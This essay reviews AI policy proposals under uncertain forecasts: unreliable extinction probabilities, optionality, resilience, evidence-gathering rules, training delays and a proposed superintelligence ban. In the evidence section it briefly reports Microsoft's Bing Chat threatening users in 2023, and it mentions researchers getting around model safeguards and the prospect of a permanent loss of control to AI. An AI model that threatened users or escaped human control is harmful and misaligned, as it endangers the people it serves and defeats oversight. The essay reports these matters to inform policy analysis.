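Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't estimate the probability that AI will kill everyone and weigh it like any other risk, because the estimates have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from a large asteroid, even though nobody has seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. There is no comparable theory for AI, so the estimates rest on personal judgement and vary enormously.

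| Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, from the 2022 tournament | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of forecasts end at | 0.25% | Close to 0% |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| Highest quarter of forecasts begin at | 12% | 1% |

A forecaster's record can't settle whether their estimates of rare dangers are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a number below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Yet such small probabilities come up so rarely that the two forecasters' scores would be almost identical. If the cautious forecaster's minimum is ε, the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ under one common scoring rule and 1/ε⁶ under another. With a minimum of 1%, that means about a hundred million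 forecasts under the first rule and a trillion under the second.

The difference matters because governments might multiply the probability of extinction by the number of deaths. With eight billion people alive, a 1% risk means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% risk means 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. They fear that governments would take drastic measures, such as stopping AI development, because of estimates made without any method.

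They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. They say the superforecasters deserve more trust than the AI experts if one has to choose between them. They wrote this before the Forecasting Research Institute published its scores, in which the superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four AI questions. Those scores weaken the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimates, though they don't show that the experts are right about extinction.

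Unreliable probabilities can also be an argument for precaution. Officials need probabilities for a normal cost-benefit analysis, and Hopster defends the precautionary principle for cases where that analysis doesn't work. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI meets Gardiner's condition about probabilities better than almost anything else.

They avoid this conclusion by putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore leave aside the reasons why forecasters might have underestimated the risk. The strict precautionary principle does the opposite and puts the burden on the developer. Both sides decide in advance who should lose when nobody knows the answer. Better forecasts would leave fewer cases to argue about, but they would not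 end the dispute, because it is about values.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on the essay asks how they can be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. They could reply that people often know whether a measure raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is, as with seat belts. But this reply is hard for them to use, because in *AI as Normal Technology* they say that even the direction of many policies' effects is uncertain. Their criticism counts against any policy that relies on a particular risk estimate, whether a high one to justify a ban or a low one to justify doing nothing.

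They would like governments to adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader replied that the policies should also do some good if the risk is high, which seems right. More recently, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) said they expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They plan regular tests to give early warning of this.

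A government can compare policies without deciding which forecasters to believe. If we use the experts' median of 3% as the chance that AI is dangerous in the earlier table, the delay is better than full speed by about 22 points. If we use the superforecasters' 0.38%, full speed is better, but by less than 2 points. The government would therefore lose much more by wrongly choosing full speed than by wrongly choosing the delay.

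This result depends on the invented values, and it assumes that the delay cannot backfire. If the delay added two percentage points to the chance of the −1,000 outcome, for example by letting a careless rival take the lead, nearly all of its 22-point advantage would disappear. Anyone who proposes a delay has to explain why it is unlikely to backfire, however dangerous they think AI is.

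## Which policies work without predicting milestones?

A policy that names no date can still depend on a forecast. A government that waits for warning signs is betting that they will appear early enough to be useful, and one that pauses development is betting that rivals won't use the time to overtake it. Policymakers can assess each proposal by asking what they would still have to predict, how much they would waste if AI progress slowed, and what would go wrong if it suddenly jumped.

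### Preparing to regulate

Optionality is the ability to choose later. A government keeps it by building up information, staff and legal powers before it needs them. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid strict rules on AI for now and get ready to regulate it well later. They make four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that AI will change society within ten years at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
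- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to get the benefits and limit the risks.
- Governments will have to oversee any technology this powerful that also has military uses.
- Building the institutions for this takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

Most of the proposed measures are ways to gather information. Companies would send sensitive details, such as the results of internal safety tests, to a government office and publish the rest. The Biden administration proposed a similar reporting rule, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Auditors would check whether companies follow their own safety plans. Employees could warn officials about a serious danger without losing their jobs, even if the company had broken no law.

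Governments would also test more models, help laboratories protect their models from theft, and hire more experts. AISI receives roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little. They suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency.

Winter and Bullock want rules that officials can change quickly. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underneath R1. California would have needed a new bill to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set and update such thresholds.

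The "radical" part is that they think governments should spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on these measures. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, they write, the other 5% would justify its cost a thousand times over. This goes too far, because whether a measure is worth its cost depends on how much good it does when it works. Experts and political attention are also scarce in a way that money isn't, since an official who spends a year on a useless measure can't spend that year on a useful one.

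Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for people who would leave AI to the market. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because countries burned dirtier fuels instead. But hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important to warfare as those weapons are, governments will certainly intervene, and those that have learned nothing about AI will do so clumsily. Winter and Bullock suspect that people who want no regulation usually doubt, deep down, that AI will become that powerful.

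They also reject strict rules written in advance. They argue that governments have a poor record of predicting technology, and cite the home-taping law of 1992 as one example. Bad rules are hard to remove once companies and officials have organised themselves around them. They also worry that restrictions could backfire. Since nobody can calculate whether the benefits outweigh the risks, they rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run. This is the weakest part of their case, because past benefits don't rule out a first catastrophe.

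Winter and Bullock answer several objections, including that officials who have new powers will look for excuses to use them. They reply that most of their measures produce information without giving anyone the power to forbid anything, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They leave expanded emergency powers off their list because they take the risk of abuse seriously. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company over a contract negotiation.

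Another objection is that flexible rules are less democratic, since agencies can change them without a vote. Winter and Bullock accept that flexibility and democracy are in tension, but think that a government forced to improvise in an emergency would be even less democratic. Some people would rather have private bodies regulate AI. Winter and Bullock like the idea, but someone competent in government would still have to license those bodies.

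When Bullock (2026) restated the proposal in July, readers raised two further problems. One pointed out that the US Supreme Court had just ruled that the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates much of the technology industry, is no longer politically independent. An agency whose leaders the president can fire at will may struggle to build a lasting expert staff. Another reader thought the harder problem would be deciding when to use the new powers. Winter and Bullock accept that real restrictions could become necessary once severe risks start to appear, but they give no test for recognising when that has happened. They mention if-then commitments as one kind of flexible rule, and a trigger of that kind would partly provide such a test.

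### When waiting pays

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI will cause 20 units of harm. Acting now costs 4 units and prevents the harm. Building capacity costs 1 unit and lets the government take the same action later, for another 4 units, if it gets a warning in time. Let q be the chance of a timely warning if the danger is real.

| Plan (illustration) | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 × 20 = 6 |
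| Act now | 4 |
| Build capacity and wait | 1 + 0.3 × (4q + 20(1 − q)) = 7 − 4.8q |

With a guaranteed warning, the loss from waiting is only 2.2, because in most cases the government never has to act. But waiting beats acting now only if the chance of a timely warning is above 62.5%. Between about 21% and 62.5%, building capacity is better than doing nothing but worse than acting now. This supports Bullock's claim that people who want strict rules should still prefer optionality to the present situation, but it doesn't show that they should stop asking for them.

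The threshold depends heavily on the size and likelihood of the harm. If the harm is 100 instead of 20, waiting beats acting now only if a timely warning is more than 94% likely. If the harm is 100 but has only a 3% chance, waiting beats acting now however unlikely a warning is. So optionality suits people who think catastrophe is unlikely much better than people who think it is likely, even though its supporters present it as a policy for people who disagree.

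False alarms also make waiting less attractive. If the government acted needlessly in one out of five cases where AI was safe, the original threshold would rise from 62.5% to about 74%.

Capacity can also improve the chance of acting in time by making the government faster. Suppose the time between the first warning and the harm averages 12 months but varies a great deal, with the harm equally likely to strike in any month if it hasn't struck already. Then

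chance of acting in time = e^(−response time / average warning)

A government that needs 12 months to respond succeeds 37% of the time, while one that needs only 3 months because it has staff and legal powers ready succeeds 78% of the time, well above the threshold. If progress goes twice as fast and the average warning shrinks to 6 months, even the faster government succeeds only 61% of the time and would have done slightly better to act at the start.

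Sudden progress is therefore the main objection to optionality. Britain's AISI already has expert staff and early access to models, which is much of what Winter and Bullock want, but it still expected its hardest test network to last much longer than it did. Capacity also takes years to build, so an agency that starts hiring now may not be ready if Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027.

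In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, Toby Ord argues that people probably won't know when AI will transform the world until it is already doing so, and that by then it will be too late for anything except knee-jerk responses. Winter and Bullock would agree that governments can't put off preparing. But Ord's argument is also a reason not to put off the restrictions themselves, if those take a long time to design and enforce.

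### Defences that don't depend on the model

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI policy should centre on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand a shock, limit the damage and recover. They doubt that anyone can establish the risks of AI before people use it, so they have little faith in policies that require officials to do that. Lawsuits can help after harm occurs, but the cause is often hard to prove, and the threat of being sued may discourage useful products.

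They would put most defences outside the AI model. Someone who wants to trick a company's employees can ask a model to find their social media profiles, pick targets and write friendly emails. None of these requests is obviously harmful, and the model lacks the information to distinguish a marketing email from a fraudulent one. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the attack whichever model wrote the message. Similarly, a company that sells dangerous biological materials can check its customers without knowing how capable their chatbots are.

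Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right. They complain that researchers study AI's harmful abilities intensively but know very little about how criminals use it. Existing collections of AI accidents rely on news reports, so they reflect what journalists found interesting. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest judging every AI policy partly by how much people would learn from it. For example, publishing a model makes it easier for outsiders to study but harder to monitor how people use it.

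Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals are "no regret" policies, which would help however AI develops. These include early warning systems, accident reporting, more technical experts in government and support for a free press. Others, such as open models and competing regulators, might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. That is possible with regulators, but not with a model that people have already downloaded.

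Kapoor and colleagues restated the case for resilience in November 2026, when they announced a new research organisation, STABL. They now call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it "must become central", with alignment as only one of a broad set of defences. They accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but object to treating the status quo as the goal. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when attackers have such models.

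Every defence still depends at least partly on what attackers can do. Staff training stops some fraudulent emails, but standard practices didn't protect AISI's hardened network. People who build defences need some idea of what a stronger model will attack, even if they don't need to predict when it will arrive.

Resilience can also get worse as people adopt AI. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, is rapidly coming to depend on AI, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to manage the risks. In their earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor saw no rapid adoption of AI in important tasks, and expected organisations to trust AI with serious work only after it had proved itself on less serious work. If operators skip that step, a faulty model could do damage in many places before anyone learns from the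 first accident.

Suppose the government in the earlier example can also improve resilience by spending another 1 on backups and repair plans, which halve the harm if it acts too late. With a 60% chance of a timely warning, capacity alone has an expected cost of 4.12, acting now costs 4, and capacity with backups has an expected cost of 3.92. The combination is cheapest, even though neither capacity nor backups would be worth choosing alone.

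This works only if the backups halve the harm. A hospital can restore its records after an attack, but nobody can recover from extinction or from a permanent loss of control to AI. For harms like these, the backups would add 1 to the cost without reducing the harm. This objection applies to resilience measures that help people recover, but not to checks on people who buy dangerous materials, which may stop an engineered pandemic from starting.

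### Getting evidence before it is too late

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that if governments demand strong evidence of danger before restricting AI, that evidence may never appear. Companies hold much of the information about their models and have little reason to publish anything embarrassing. If officials wait for proof of harm before requiring disclosure, they may never see the documents that contain it.

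Casper and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users after its release in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining how it had happened. Companies may even avoid writing about such problems internally. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a possible defect can later help the other side in court.

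To avoid this trap, they separate limits on what developers may do with AI from requirements about how developers do it. Similarly, a government can ban a food ingredient or require a label that lists the ingredients. Scientific uncertainty may be a good reason to postpone the ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label helps reduce the uncertainty.

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of this kind. For example, developers would register their most advanced models, assess the risks, report serious incidents, and describe how they would shut a model down. Courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. A company that had documented a danger would find it hard to argue in court that nobody had foreseen it, which would also give it a reason to be careful. In February 2025, they found nine of the 15 goals fully in place in the EU, but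 only one each in Britain and the United States. California and New York have since passed laws that require leading developers to publish their safety policies.

Registration needs less foresight than most regulation. If the threshold for training computation is too low, some companies fill in forms unnecessarily, whereas a ban with the same threshold could keep a useful product off the market. Officials can therefore set the registration threshold low enough to cover efficient models such as R1, which a higher one would miss.

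Casper and colleagues consider the objection that disclosure could lead gradually to much stricter rules. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people, which is the purpose of evidence. They also criticise a 2024 article in which 17 researchers, including Bommasani, called for a high standard of evidence for policies that commit governments heavily. Casper and colleagues call the article's recommendations unworkably vague and say five of the 17 had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

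More specific proposals followed in 2025. Governments could encourage companies to have outsiders test a model before release, and could collect reports of harm afterwards. They could also protect independent researchers, who often have to get around a model's safeguards to find out whether criminals could misuse it. Doing this usually breaks the company's terms of service and may lead to a ban or a lawsuit. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for people who do it in good faith.

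Officials could also agree in advance how they would respond to particular evidence. People who disagree about when a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. These would be if-then commitments made by governments instead of companies.

An example from Casper and colleagues also shows the limits of evidence. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it exploded on the tenth, and that record made it easier for engineers to ignore the warnings. A shuttle with a one in ten chance of disaster on each flight would survive nine flights 39% of the time, so the record was weak evidence of safety. Better reports might have led people to take the warnings seriously. But even excellent evidence may not help officials if a danger gives no sign in advance, or if a new AI model replaces the tested one within months.

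### Slowing down or stopping

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said the company would extend it if necessary.

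Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues. This has much less effect on the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The delay still serves its purpose if Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect the model from theft. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post sharing Amodei's explanation, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. How much this helps depends on what those researchers achieve.

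Amodei also proposed a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to help build better ones. This slows the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so it has a larger effect than delaying a single training run. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland predicts that if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid acceleration, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months, if the requirement began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model. He stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

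Delay is attractive because it gives people more time whatever date they expect. For the earlier example, in which safeguards will be ready in six years, the table shows the chance that dangerous AI arrives first, assuming that every developer delays and that work on the safeguards continues at the same rate.

| Expected arrival (illustration) | No delay | 3-day delay | 2-month delay | 1-year delay |
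|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10, standard deviation 4 years | 15.9% | 15.8% | 14.9% | 10.6% |
| Year 4, standard deviation 2 years | 84.1% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 69.1% |

Both forecasters benefit from a delay, so they can support one without settling their disagreement. But three days barely matters to either of them, and a delay long enough to matter is much harder to arrange. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, the United States could lose its entire lead by stopping alone for a year.

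*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". Amodei thinks that AI will bring great benefits, that companies can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He would slow development with laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. He also wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

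Lifland supports much of this but thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. No American lead is that long, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. His plan doesn't need a date for dangerous AI, but it depends on judgements about whether China would negotiate and how large the American lead is, and either could be wrong.

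U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of mental tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

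The temporary pause bill would deal with the problem of lead time by making developers wait until an agency is ready, whereas optionality requires the agency to be ready before the danger arrives. Officials wouldn't need to guess how soon the agency would be ready or the danger would arrive, at least inside the United States. But a slow or badly run agency could hold up useful AI for years, and Congress would have little protection against that.

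The permanent ban still requires officials to recognise superintelligence. The definition includes systems that people could easily modify to reach the forbidden level, so it accounts for some progress after training. But officials and companies could argue for a long time about whether a model matches human ability across a "broad range" of tasks, because today's models outperform most people at mathematics yet can't organise a children's party. A developer might also cross the line unintentionally and find out only from the tests.

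Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faces long odds in a Congress controlled by Republicans, who have struggled to agree on much milder rules. Winter and Bullock's final argument for optionality is based on this kind of political difficulty. It is a good argument about what to try first, but political forecasts can also be wrong, and Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift.

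### Preparing for early and late arrival

No single plan suits every arrival date, but people can spread their work across several plans, as Ord recommends in *Broad Timelines*. He thinks the community working on AI should, as a whole, prepare for both early and late arrival, though each person may concentrate on one. He would put somewhat more effort into early arrival than its probability alone suggests, because people will be least prepared then.

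Suppose there is a 20% chance of early arrival, and each doubling of spending on either case, early or late, adds a fixed benefit if that case happens. If that benefit is the same for both, the best plan puts 20% of the money into early arrival. If it is twice as large for early arrival because so few people have worked on it, the best share rises to a third. The rest still goes to late arrival because the first projects aimed at it are worth more than the last ones aimed at early arrival.

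Ord thinks governments, academics and charities do too little about early arrival. But he suspects that specialists in AI safety may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it, and may be neglecting work whose effects grow over time, such as starting a research field or training students. He recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what that meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice.

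Work aimed at a late arrival also has to suit a different world. Ord writes that by 2035 China might have a strong chip industry, other companies might lead AI, and unemployment might have made voters far more willing to regulate. A campaign built around today's politicians would be useless by then, and a proposal that seems impossible now might be popular. He advises people who take late arrival seriously to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in power now.

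A mixture of policies can protect people against more than one kind of surprise, but the policies have to be compatible. Reporting rules, whistleblower protection and better security are compatible with almost any other policy. Winter and Bullock's promise to hold off on strict rules conflicts with a ban, and so does Narayanan and Kapoor's support for open models. A government that tries to adopt every policy may also find that they all need the same few experts.

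| Policy | What people still have to predict | Cost if AI slows | Failure if AI jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optionality | Whether a warning will come early enough to act on | Public money and experts' time | Harm arrives before the agency is ready or has decided to act |
| Resilience | What attackers will target, and whether society can recover | Low, because the defences also stop ordinary attacks | New attacks get through, or the first failure is permanent |
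| Gathering evidence | Which facts officials will need | Mostly paperwork | The evidence describes an older model |
| Waiting periods and short delays | How long safeguards take, and whether rivals will also wait | Slightly later products | A few weeks or months are too short to finish the safeguards |
| Long pause or ban | Whether officials can recognise the forbidden systems, and whether other countries will comply | Useful models arrive late or never | The jump happens in another country, or in a model that officials thought was legal |
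| Portfolio across dates | The rough chances of early and late arrival | Some of the work on early arrival is wasted | Long-term projects finish too late |
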